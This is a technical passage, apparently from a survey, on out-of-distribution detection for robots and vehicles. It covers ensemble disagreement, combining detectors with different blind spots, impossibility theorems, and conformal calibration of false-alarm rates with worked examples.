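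They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with five networks in each. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall. But when the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same on shifted and familiar images, and any differences were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement rose mainly because the individual networks were less certain, which a single network's output can also show. In a related comparison, one larger network performed about as well as an ensemble of four smaller ones and improved on many of the same images.

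This is a serious objection to adding a disagreement score to a detector that already uses the softmax score, because the two may raise alarms on much the same inputs. However, the shifted images were new, blurred or otherwise altered pictures of classes the networks had learned, so the experiments do not show whether disagreement adds information when an entirely new kind of object appears. Nor do they show that ensembles are useless. The 2026 survey reports that deep ensembles have consistently detected OOD inputs better than approximate Bayesian methods, another family of uncertainty estimates.

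Copies of larger networks may disagree even less. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove for a simplified kind of network that an infinite ensemble of very flexible models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network already averages over many smaller models inside it, so separate copies end up alike.

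To test the effect of averaging, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and measured disagreement between the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew, disagreement on photographs of house numbers dropped sharply, and the AUROC for detecting those photographs fell slowly. In another experiment, widening the networks also reduced disagreement, but the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing among handwritten digits rose slightly. A smaller score can still rank inputs correctly if it also shrinks on familiar inputs, but an alarm threshold set for the narrower networks may not work for the wider ones.

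### Training the copies to disagree

One response is to train the members to differ more. Qutub, Paulitsch and colleagues did this in *Situation Monitor* for a network that finds objects in driving images. They duplicated only the network's final layers, so two output heads share the same image features. Duplication alone did not help because the heads learned similar representations.

They therefore added two terms to the training objective. One rewards the heads for agreeing on the position and size of boxes around real objects and for disagreeing on boxes that match no object. The other penalises similarity between the heads' class scores. The novelty score measures how much the heads' boxes differ across the image. They trained the network on KITTI, a set of driving images, and used everyday photographs from the COCO collection as OOD inputs. The first term alone gave an AUROC of 0.924.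 Adding the second raised it to 0.983 and reduced the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate from 15.1% to 10.3%.

Everyday photographs differ greatly from driving images, so this was an easy test. The researchers did not want alarms on images from other driving datasets, and the scores on those images overlapped with the scores on familiar ones. This overlap makes sense if the network still finds objects accurately in those images, but the researchers did not measure that.

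Making members disagree everywhere would also cause false alarms. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, try to confine disagreement to novel inputs. They start with a trained classifier and an unlabelled batch that mixes familiar and novel images. To make each member, they label the whole batch with one arbitrary class, different for each member, and continue training the classifier on this batch and the correctly labelled training data.

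The network learns the false label more slowly for familiar images than for novel ones, because the label conflicts with what it has already learned about familiar images. The researchers stop training when accuracy on held-out familiar images begins to fall. By then, each member of the ensemble gives the novel images its own false label but still labels most familiar images correctly. With five CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and the other five as novel, the method's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble. At a detection rate of 95%, the false-alarm rate fell from 61% to 43%, which is still far too high for a robot that stops at every alarm. The method also needs a batch that already contains the novelty, so it cannot protect a vehicle the first time it encounters that novelty.

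Forcing diversity among the copies can make their predictions worse. Abe (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers and found that encouraging diversity often harmed the performance of large networks, while discouraging it was often harmless. However, the average precision of Qutub and colleagues' object detector rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.6%, when they added the diversity term.

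### The computing cost on board

An ensemble of M full copies needs M sets of weights and M evaluations of every input. Running the copies in parallel saves time but does not reduce the computation or storage. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that the networks must all fit in the graphics processor's memory or be spread over several processors. These demands are minor for ten tiny pedestrian predictors but substantial for a robot policy with billions of weights.

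Fine-tuning copies from one pre-trained model saves training time but not computation on the robot. It also tends to make the copies too similar, as *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) warns. Römer and colleagues' copies still differed enough to be useful. The researchers measured the cost of their detector on the real robot tasks:

| Models compared | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time relative to the policy alone |
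|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 78% | 251 ms | 2.48 times |
| Two copies | 73% | 89 ms | 1.53 times |
| Two copies, compared at one point with one noise sample | 70% | 32 ms | 1.19 times |
| One copy and a version with random changes to its weights | 68% | 29 ms | 1.17 times |

The first two rows use four points along the path and eight noise samples. Judging by the figures, the policy takes about 170 ms to generate a set of movements alone, and about 420 ms with four copies. Using two copies and a single comparison keeps most of the accuracy and adds about an eighth as much time. Qutub and colleagues avoided most of the duplication with a shared network. They also halved the width of some of its internal layers, so the version with two heads has 42 million weights, compared with 48 million in the original.

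## Why different detectors notice different shifts

Copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, so engineers also combine detectors of different kinds. This catches more shifts only if the detectors miss different ones. Every detector has blind spots, which are kinds of shift that barely change its novelty score. A blind spot can come from the features the detector uses or from the formula that turns those features into a score.

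### Where blind spots come from

Most detectors calculate their score from a feature vector h(x) rather than from the image x. If a familiar image x and an unfamiliar image x′ have the same features, h(x) = h(x′), every score calculated from those features is the same for both. Engineers often want features to stay the same when picture quality changes. For example, a network that recognizes pedestrians works better if light fog barely alters its features, but a detector that uses only those features then cannot detect the fog.

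A detector's performance can depend heavily on the features it uses. *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques* (Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski, 2023) reports results for detecting house numbers with MobileNetV2, a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The detector, the Local Outlier Factor, compares how densely training examples surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. With the same network, formula and test images, its AUROC rose from 0.761 using the usual features from the end of the network to 0.927 using features from several layers, including early ones that respond to shapes and textures.

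More features can also make detection worse. With a different network, WideResNet, the same change lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 from 0.903 to 0.848.

The formula also discards information. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a classifier for two crescent-shaped groups of points on a plane. They placed three clusters of OOD points around the crescents and applied four scores to the same network:

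- The Mahalanobis distance detected only cluster A, which was far from all the training data.
- The reconstruction error of a simple linear compression detected clusters A and B.
- The softmax score detected points on or near the boundary between the two classes.
- A score based on the labels of the nearest training examples detected only cluster C, whose neighbours came from both classes.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together detected 62.7% of the OOD points. The other two scores together detected 95.9%, and all four detected 99.5%. Choosing a good pair therefore mattered much more than adding the remaining two scores, at least for these hand-placed clusters.

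The shifts a detector misses also depend on the network. In Walkowiak and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100 images, the softmax score did better than the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet (0.872 against 0.820), but worse on MobileNetV2 (0.823 against 0.869). A ranking of detectors published for one network may therefore not hold for the robot's network.

### Three encoders on small images

Engineers would like to know a detector's blind spots before any unfamiliar input arrives. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) tries to predict them from familiar images alone. The system, EncMin2L, uses three existing encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a feature vector. CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, produces 512 features. DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels,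 produces 768 and captures fine differences in what an image shows. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, which mainly describe texture and other low-level detail.

For each encoder, Bhuyan trained two diffusion models, one on the raw features and one on features rescaled to have the same mean and spread, for six in all. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise, in this case from familiar feature vectors. It also gives the log-likelihood of a new feature vector, log p(h), and a low value indicates novelty.

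He then calculated two diagnostics for each model. One measures how much of the variation in log-likelihood the class labels explain:

η² = SS_between / SS_total

SS_total is the sum of squared differences between each familiar image's log-likelihood and the overall average. SS_between is the part due to differences between the class averages. A high η² means the model's log-likelihoods reflect differences between classes, so the model should be good at detecting new classes.

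The other diagnostic measures how far the average log-likelihood falls when blur and noise are added to familiar images:

Δμ = μ_clean − μ_corrupt

A large Δμ should mean that the model is good at detecting corruption. Neither calculation needs any images from an OOD test set.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the models trained on rescaled features gave these results:

| Detector | η² | Δμ | AUROC, house numbers (SVHN) | AUROC, new classes (CIFAR-100) | AUROC, corruptions (CIFAR-10C) |
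|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.096 | 282 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.243 | 81 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.109 | 4,171 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All six models combined | – | – | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

DINOv2 was the best encoder for detecting new classes but did little better than chance on corruptions. Bhuyan attributes this to its training, which makes its features stable when an image is corrupted. ResNet-50 had the opposite pattern.

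Across the six models, Δμ had a rank correlation of 1 with performance on corruptions, and η² had a rank correlation of 0.77 with performance on new classes. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the six models come from only three encoders, and the scores of the two models for each encoder have a rank correlation of about 0.92 on familiar images. Log-likelihoods also tend to vary more when there are more features. Dividing each Δμ by the number of features still puts DINOv2 last, but it lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.83. Bhuyan also warns that blur and noise may not predict how a detector responds to weather or sensor faults, which matter more for a vehicle.

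EncMin2L puts the six scores on a common scale and uses the lowest, most alarming one (a later section explains this minimum rule). It did not beat the best encoder on any of the three test sets in the table, but it had no serious weakness on them. It reached at least 0.999 on textures and faces, which were easy for the individual encoders too. A single diffusion model trained on all three feature vectors joined together had 2.3 times as many parameters as EncMin2L. It did worse on house numbers (0.927) and new classes (0.895) but slightly better on corruptions (0.973).

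Removing one encoder at a time showed what each contributed. Without CLIP, the AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.951 to 0.829. Without DINOv2, the AUROC on new classes fell to 0.830, and without ResNet-50, the AUROC on corruptions fell to 0.834. But removing an encoder could also help slightly on other shifts. For example, removing ResNet-50 raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.963.

The diffusion models probably cause part of DINOv2's blind spot. A nearest-neighbour detector using the same DINOv2 features had an AUROC of 0.867 on corruptions, against about 0.57 for the diffusion models, so the features must contain information about corruption that the log-likelihood does not capture well. Bhuyan's diagnostic supports this, because corruption cut DINOv2's η² from 0.243 to 0.112, which could not happen if the features had stayed the same. The nearest-neighbour detector also beat the whole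 combination on house numbers (0.978) and new classes (0.976), so a better score on one encoder could replace much of the system, though not for detecting corruptions.

The result also depends on which data counts as familiar. When Bhuyan used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the combination's AUROC on house numbers was 0.806, while CLIP alone reached 0.903. DINOv2 scored 0.642 and ResNet-50 scored 0.519, close to chance. A detector that cannot detect a shift can still hurt the combination, because it gives some familiar images scores that trigger false alarms.

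All of these tests used 32 × 32 pixel photographs, enlarged to suit the encoders. The results show that detectors using different features can miss different shifts, but not that these three encoders would work well with a robot's camera.

### BROAD: five kinds of shift

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, carried out a broader test with larger photographs. Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet as familiar data and covers five kinds of shift:

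- New classes: photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
- Adversarial attacks: images altered with two well-established attack methods.
- Synthetic images: pictures of ImageNet classes produced by two kinds of image generator.
- Corruptions: blur, noise, snow and increased brightness, all at the highest intensity in a standard set.
- Multiple labels: photographs that prominently show at least two known classes, for which a classifier has no single correct answer.

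The researchers compared 17 existing scores on two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. These are some of the AUROCs for the vision transformer:

| Score | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Energy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
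| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Mixture of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The Mahalanobis distance over all layers was the best single score for attacks and corruptions. But its AUROC of 0.26 on multiple labels means it usually gave a photograph with two known objects a lower novelty score than an ordinary ImageNet photograph. An engineer who tested it only on corrupted images would miss this.

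Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that existing detectors work reliably only on the shifts researchers designed them for, mostly new classes. The vision transformer's results largely fit this conclusion, but with ResNet-50, all 17 scores did better on corruptions than on new classes. The corruptions were severe, which probably made them easier to detect, but the result shows that a detector can work well on a shift its designers did not have in mind. A safer conclusion is that good results on one kind of shift do not predict good results on another.

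The researchers then combined several scores by modelling which combinations of values are normal. For each familiar image, they put the scores into a vector s and fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

p(s) = Σᵢ πᵢ N(s; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Each component i has a weight πᵢ, a mean μᵢ and a covariance matrix Σᵢ. The combined novelty score is −log p(s), which is high when the values are unusual together, even if each is ordinary on its own. The researchers fitted ten components to the correctly classified images in a held-out set of 45,000. They left out the misclassified images because these often have unusual scores despite being familiar.

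On the vision transformer, the mixture's average AUROC was 0.844, compared with 0.776 for the best single score. The mixture rarely beat the best score for a particular shift, but its average was higher because it avoided very poor results. On ResNet-50, the best mixture averaged 0.739. The paper reports an improvement of 4.04 percentage points, but that is relative to a score called ReAct. Another score, SHE, averaged 0.719, so the improvement over the best single score was only about two points.

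The two mixtures of eight scores took 10 to 14 times as long as running the network alone, which would be too slow for many robots. A version with five faster scores added only 19 to 25% to the network's running time and still averaged 0.827 on the vision transformer. On ResNet-50 it averaged 0.723, hardly better than SHE.

### When two detectors complement each other

To avoid redundancy, Guille-Escuret and colleagues left out scores that were highly correlated with others on familiar images. Bhuyan similarly suggests adding an encoder only if its scores have a rank correlation below 0.5 with those of every encoder already chosen. His three encoders met this condition, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.39.

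Two detectors are complementary if each catches some unfamiliar inputs that the other misses. A low correlation between their scores on familiar data is a useful sign of this, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Engineers can check the correlation before deployment because they have plenty of familiar data, but they cannot fully check for missed detections without examples of the shifts that the robot will encounter.

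In BROAD, two detectors tested on ResNet-50 were weak on different datasets. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.88 on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, but only 0.29 on ImageNet-O, a set of new classes chosen to mislead classifiers. The Mahalanobis distance in the last layer had an AUROC of 0.63 on iNaturalist and 0.84 on ImageNet-O. Both datasets contain new classes, so an engineer could not choose between the detectors from the label "semantic shift" alone.

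Two detectors can miss the same shift even if their scores are uncorrelated on familiar data. Suppose each input consists of three independent numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which vary around zero in familiar data. One detector uses |x₁| as its score and another uses |x₂|, so their scores are uncorrelated. If a shift adds 100 to x₃ and leaves the other two numbers alone, neither score changes. Each detector therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, and so does any combination of them. Similarly, one detector on a robot might measure an image's brightness and another its sharpness, and both would miss a strange object photographed in good light and good focus.

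In one of Kaur and colleagues' image tests, combining detectors did not help at a fixed false-alarm rate. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on pictures of seas, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble some of the training classes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the softmax score detected 34.1% of these pictures, a variant called ODIN 35.1%, and the Mahalanobis distance 20.3%. The combined detector found only 32.1%, although it had a higher AUROC than any of the three. Either the detectors missed many of the same pictures or the combination made poor use of their differences at that threshold.

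Detectors whose scores are highly correlated on familiar data can still respond differently to a shift, so neither is necessarily redundant. For example, a car might calculate a brightness score for each of its two forward cameras. In normal driving the scores rise and fall together, so a rule that drops correlated detectors would discard one. If mud then covers the left camera, only the left score changes. A Gaussian mixture of the two scores could detect the mud even before either score became unusual on its own, because the scores would no longer match. Correlation is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist detectors, but engineers still need to test them on the shifts they expect.

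### Why no score detects every shift

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no score can work against every possible shift, even if it uses perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution P. Complementary detectors may therefore still be useful however good a score is.

A novelty score reduces an input with many dimensions to one number, and many different inputs usually receive the same number. It is therefore possible to construct a distribution, Q, that produces each score as often as the distribution of familiar inputs, P, but with different inputs. Any threshold then flags the same share of both, so the detection rate always equals the false-alarm rate and the AUROC is 0.5.

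Suppose a delivery robot meets four kinds of scene: open pavements 40% of the time, and crossings, driveways and bus stops 20% each. With the score −log p, open pavements score 0.92 and the other three score 1.61. The robot then moves to a district where 40% of scenes are open pavements and 60% are crossings. The distribution has changed, but 40% of scenes still score 0.92 and 60% still score 1.61, so a detector that checks this score one scene at a time cannot detect the move.

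The proof also covers combined detectors, because a Gaussian mixture of eight scores, or a rule that takes the highest novelty score from three encoders, still turns each input into one number. Adding a detector can catch shifts that the others miss, but the combination will always miss some. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must specify which shifts matter before they compare detectors.

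One objection is that the proof relies on shifts an engineer might not want to detect. For example, every scene in the robot's new district is familiar, and the robot can probably handle each one. But if P and Q have no inputs in common, a perfect density model separates them completely, because p(x) is zero for every input from Q. So the theorem does not rule out a detector that flags any input that could never occur in the familiar data.

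Real density models fall far short of this. Models trained on pictures of clothing have given higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on CIFAR-10 have done the same for house numbers. Some researchers suggest that such images do lie in dense regions of the familiar distribution. These regions could be so small that they contain almost no total probability, which would explain why the images never appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible, since nobody would expect a house number to turn up in CIFAR-10 however many images they drew, and instead blame errors in the models' estimates of p(x).

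It is also hard to learn the limits of the familiar data from examples. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs in every case, however many examples it uses. This is because any finite training set is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two.

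Detection is easier when every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The algorithm that Garov and Chaudhuri propose then amounts to accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a training example, much like a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the training set grows. If the familiar data also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

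Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. A gap may well separate house numbers from photographs of animals. But fog that thickens gradually leaves no gap between clear and foggy images, and features that are insensitive to fog would remove any gap that did exist.

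## Turning a raw score into a promised false-alarm rate

With enough familiar data, engineers can control how often a detector raises an alarm on familiar inputs, even though they can't list every shift it will miss. The usual method replaces the raw novelty score with its rank among the scores of familiar inputs. Ranks also put different detectors on one scale, so many rules for combining detectors start with this step.

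### Why a raw score means little by itself

SMIRK's detector raises an alarm when its mean squared error exceeds 0.004. That threshold would be far too low for a Mahalanobis detector. If a network produces 2,048 features and they are Gaussian, as the method assumes, a familiar input scores about 2,048 on average. An energy score can be negative. A softmax score of 0.05 does not mean that the input has a 5% chance of being unfamiliar, or that 5% of familiar inputs score as high.

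If an engineer added the raw scores from different detectors, the detector with the largest numbers would determine almost every alarm. Magesh and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to combine, for example, an energy score with Mahalanobis distances from several layers.

The share of familiar inputs that would score at least as high as the new one is more useful than the raw score. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig et al., 2021) treats OOD detection as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the input comes from the familiar distribution. This share is the test's p-value. Nobody knows it exactly, so engineers estimate it from a calibration set.

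### The conformal p-value on ten scores

Suppose that the calibration set has n inputs with scores s₁ to sₙ, and that a new input has the score s. The conformal p-value is:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

Take ten invented calibration scores: 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.7. Five new inputs would get these p-values:

| New score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
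|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| 4.2 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| 40 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

Engineers can promise a false-alarm rate of at most α by having the detector raise an alarm when p ≤ α. With α at 20%, it flags the last three inputs. The same rule can be written as a threshold on the raw score, so the robot doesn't have to count scores while it is running. To find the threshold, engineers sort the calibration scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is position 9, so the detector raises an alarm on any score above 2.9.

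Adding 1 counts the new input as part of the ranking. Haroush and colleagues explain that without it the p-value could be zero, and the detector would then flag the input no matter how low a false-alarm rate the engineer had chosen.

The last two rows of the table show a drawback of using ranks. A score of 40 is far more extreme than 4.2, but both get the same p-value because both are higher than every score in the calibration set.

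The direction of the inequality is easy to get wrong. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives unusual inputs low scores, so it counts the calibration scores that are at most as large as the new one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) gives unusual inputs high scores but prints the inequality in the same direction. Its formula, if copied literally, would give the most unusual inputs the largest p-values.

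### Why the false-alarm rate is bounded

The promised false-alarm rate depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally probable. Someone who saw the eleven scores in the example without labels could then only guess which one was new.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). If an engineer shuffles eleven recorded drives and sets one aside, the drives are exchangeable even if they are not independent. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because each frame resembles its neighbours more than it does the other frames. Contreras and colleagues avoided this problem in their calibration data by taking only one point from each recorded walk.

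Given exchangeability, a familiar input is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With ten calibration scores and α = 20%, the detector flags only the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/11, or 18.2%, which is below the promised 20%. In general, the detector flags the top ℓ places, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down, and the probability of a false alarm is ℓ/(n + 1), which never exceeds α. Ties between scores can only make false alarms rarer.

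This argument does not depend on the detector's quality, the shape of the score distribution or the number of dimensions. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even with a very poor model and a small calibration set.

The guarantee fails if engineers calibrate on the training data, because the network has already adapted to those inputs and their scores are not exchangeable with the score of a new one. Haroush and colleagues disclosed that they calibrated on training data in their main benchmark to make their results comparable with earlier work. They repeated the test with held-out data and found no meaningful change in detection, but this does not show that the shortcut is safe for other detectors. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that worn hardware or changed surroundings also break exchangeability, a problem covered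 in a later section.

### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The 2 in 11 chance is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A particular vehicle has only one set, and if it happens to contain unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low for as long as the vehicle uses it. Bates and colleagues describe the standard guarantee as one that holds on average across researchers with different datasets, which may not satisfy any one researcher.

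The variation between sets follows a known law. Suppose that the engineer replaces each calibration score with the share of all familiar inputs that score higher. If the draws are independent and the scores have no ties, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. A threshold at the ℓ-th highest calibration score has a true false-alarm rate equal to the ℓ-th smallest of these n numbers. That rate, F, follows a Beta distribution:

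F ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

The lower brackets mean rounding down. Applied to a 5% target, the formula gives these results:

| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Average true rate | Range for the middle 90% of sets | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 5.0% | 0.3–14.6% | 38% |
| 50 | 2nd highest | 3.9% | 0.7–9.1% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 50th highest | 5.0% | 3.9–6.2% | 48% |

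With 50 calibration inputs, the same procedure, even when followed correctly, could give one robot a false-alarm rate below 1% and another a rate of 9%. With 1,000 inputs, the rate is above 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets, but seldom by much more than one percentage point. The chance of exceeding 5% is lower with 50 inputs only because rounding down moves the average rate to 3.9%.

Lower false-alarm targets need more calibration data. Bates and colleagues show that the spread of the true false-alarm rate, relative to the rate itself, is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs and α is the target rate. The product nα is about the number of calibration scores above the threshold. With 1,600 calibration inputs, a true rate above 12% is very unlikely if the target is 10%, but a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible if the target is 1%.

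Novello and colleagues checked the law on real images. They divided the extra set of SVHN, a collection of house-number pictures, into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 pictures each, using about 530,000 in all. For each calibration set, they set a 10% target and measured the false-alarm rate on the remaining pictures. The 53 rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the Beta distribution predicts. With sets this large, the predicted standard deviation is only 0.3 percentage points. The rate would vary much more for a robotics team that calibrates on a few dozen runs.

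### A promise for the set in hand

Engineers can ask for a stronger guarantee, such as 90% confidence that the threshold computed from their calibration set gives a true false-alarm rate of at most 5%. This set-specific guarantee requires a higher threshold.

According to Vovk (2012), *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, the calibration set should have more than −ln δ / (2ε²) inputs to hold the false-alarm rate to ε with confidence 1 − δ. For a rate of 5% and a confidence of 90%, that means more than 460 inputs.

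The simple recipe is cautious, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution requires fewer calibration inputs. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among 45 familiar calibration inputs. The true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if all 45 fell outside the most unusual 5% of the familiar distribution. Each input does so with probability 0.95, so the probability that all of them do is 0.95⁴⁵, or 9.9%. An engineer can therefore be 90% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

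The average false-alarm rate would be only 1/46, or 2.2%, so the detector would be stricter than necessary about raising alarms and would probably miss more out-of-distribution inputs. More data reduce this problem. With 1,000 inputs, the engineer can set the threshold at the 41st highest score, for an average rate of 4.1%, and have the same confidence.

These calculations apply to a threshold rule fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues also correct the p-values so that the guarantee holds for every threshold at once, so engineers can choose a threshold later or test several p-values together. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

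### Benchmark scores after correction

The same luck affects published comparisons, because researchers measure false-alarm rates on a finite set of familiar test images. Novello and colleagues used one of Bates and colleagues' corrections to replace each measured rate with an upper limit, with 99% confidence that the limits hold at all thresholds at once. They then used these limits to recalculate AUROC, which combines the rates at all thresholds, for 18 detectors from OpenOOD.

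The scores usually fell by one to two percentage points. For a nearest-neighbour detector with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, AUROC on near-OOD images fell from 0.907 to 0.897, and the detector's false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate rose from 34.5% to 36.7%. Novello and colleagues think the correction matters because new methods often claim a lead of a fraction of a point, though they consider it small enough that the best detectors still score well.

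With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, for example, the best four detectors scored within 0.4 points of each other on near-OOD images, and the correction lowered each score by about 1.5 points. The absolute scores are therefore less certain than their printed decimals suggest. The order of the four may still reflect real differences, because all the detectors were tested on the same images, so an easy set would have raised all their scores, and their order was the same after the correction.

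The corrections were larger on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets that are mostly much smaller. On the Hepatitis dataset, correction at 95% confidence lowered the AUROC of the Isolation Forest method from 0.70 to 0.54 and that of a nearest-neighbour method from 0.53 to 0.26. The corrected figures are deliberately pessimistic and are not better estimates of the true AUROC. But they show that, on a dataset this small, a detector with a respectable score may be hardly better than chance.

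### When ten successful runs are too few

Robotics teams often calibrate on whole successful runs, which are slow to collect. The smallest p-value that n runs can produce is 1/(n + 1). With ten runs, that is 1/11, or about 9%, so no new run can reach a p-value of 5%, and a detector can guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate only by never raising an alarm. The threshold formula gives the same result, because it sets the threshold at the 11th of ten scores, which does not exist.

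An engineer could instead use the highest of the ten scores as the threshold and accept an average false-alarm rate of 9%. The true rate would then vary widely from one set of ten scores to another, and for one set in twenty it would be above 26%.

Some methods leave even fewer runs for setting the threshold. Römer and colleagues, who used as few as ten successful runs for a real-world task, vary the threshold during a run because their scores tend to be lowest at the start. They use some of the calibration runs to estimate the average score at each moment and the rest to decide how far above that average to set the threshold. If a team split ten runs evenly, five would remain for the second step, and the lowest false-alarm rate it could promise would be 1/6, or about 17%.

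A 5% target requires at least 19 successful runs, and Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 19 in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their detector predicts a surgical robot's camera view a few steps ahead and scores how much the actual view differs. They took the highest score from each run and set the threshold at the highest of those 19 scores. Using one score per run makes the promised false-alarm rate apply to a whole run instead of a single check.

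With the wrist camera, the main version of the detector raised a false alarm in 2.5% of successful runs across four surgical tasks and caught 95.6% of failures. When the researchers trained the system four times from different random starts, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% and the detection rate 93.4%. Both false-alarm rates are within the 5% target, but they are averages over several thresholds, so they vary less than the rate for a single threshold. By the Beta formula, any one threshold set from 19 runs has a 14% chance of a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

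Small corrections to the formula also matter with so few runs. Many programmers would use the 95th percentile of the calibration scores as the threshold. With 20 runs and the simplest definition of a percentile, that is the 19th-lowest score, and a new successful run has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding it, almost twice the target. The conformal formula uses the 20th-lowest score, which gives a rate of 4.8%. With 1,000 runs, the two methods would give 5.1% and 5.0%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a study of failure detection in robot manipulation, uses the uncorrected percentile and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

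*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) tries to reduce the effect of luck in another way, by averaging the thresholds from 32 random splits of its held-out successful runs. For each split, the researchers set a threshold on one half of the runs and tested it on the other. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one split, but the ranking proof applies to each threshold separately, not to their average. Reshuffling the same runs also adds no information about runs that the team never recorded.

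### What calibration leaves open

A 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over familiar inputs. If a delivery robot makes 90% of its trips by day, a detector that raises a false alarm on 1.1% of day trips and 40% of night trips still meets the 5% rate overall. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, from 2026, restates the known result that no finite calibration set can guarantee the rate for every input without further assumptions about the data.

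Engineers can guarantee a false-alarm rate for broad groups, such as day and night trips, by calibrating on each separately, but each group needs its own calibration set. With only 50 night trips, the true night rate has the wide spread shown in the second row of the table above.

The grouping must also use information available to the robot during operation. Haroush and colleagues grouped familiar images by their true class, but in operation a detector has only the class the network predicts. If the prediction is wrong, the detector compares the image with the wrong group. They prove that the false-alarm rate may then reach the target rate α times the network's accuracy, plus the network's error rate. For a network with 93% accuracy and a 5% target, this limit is about 11.7%.

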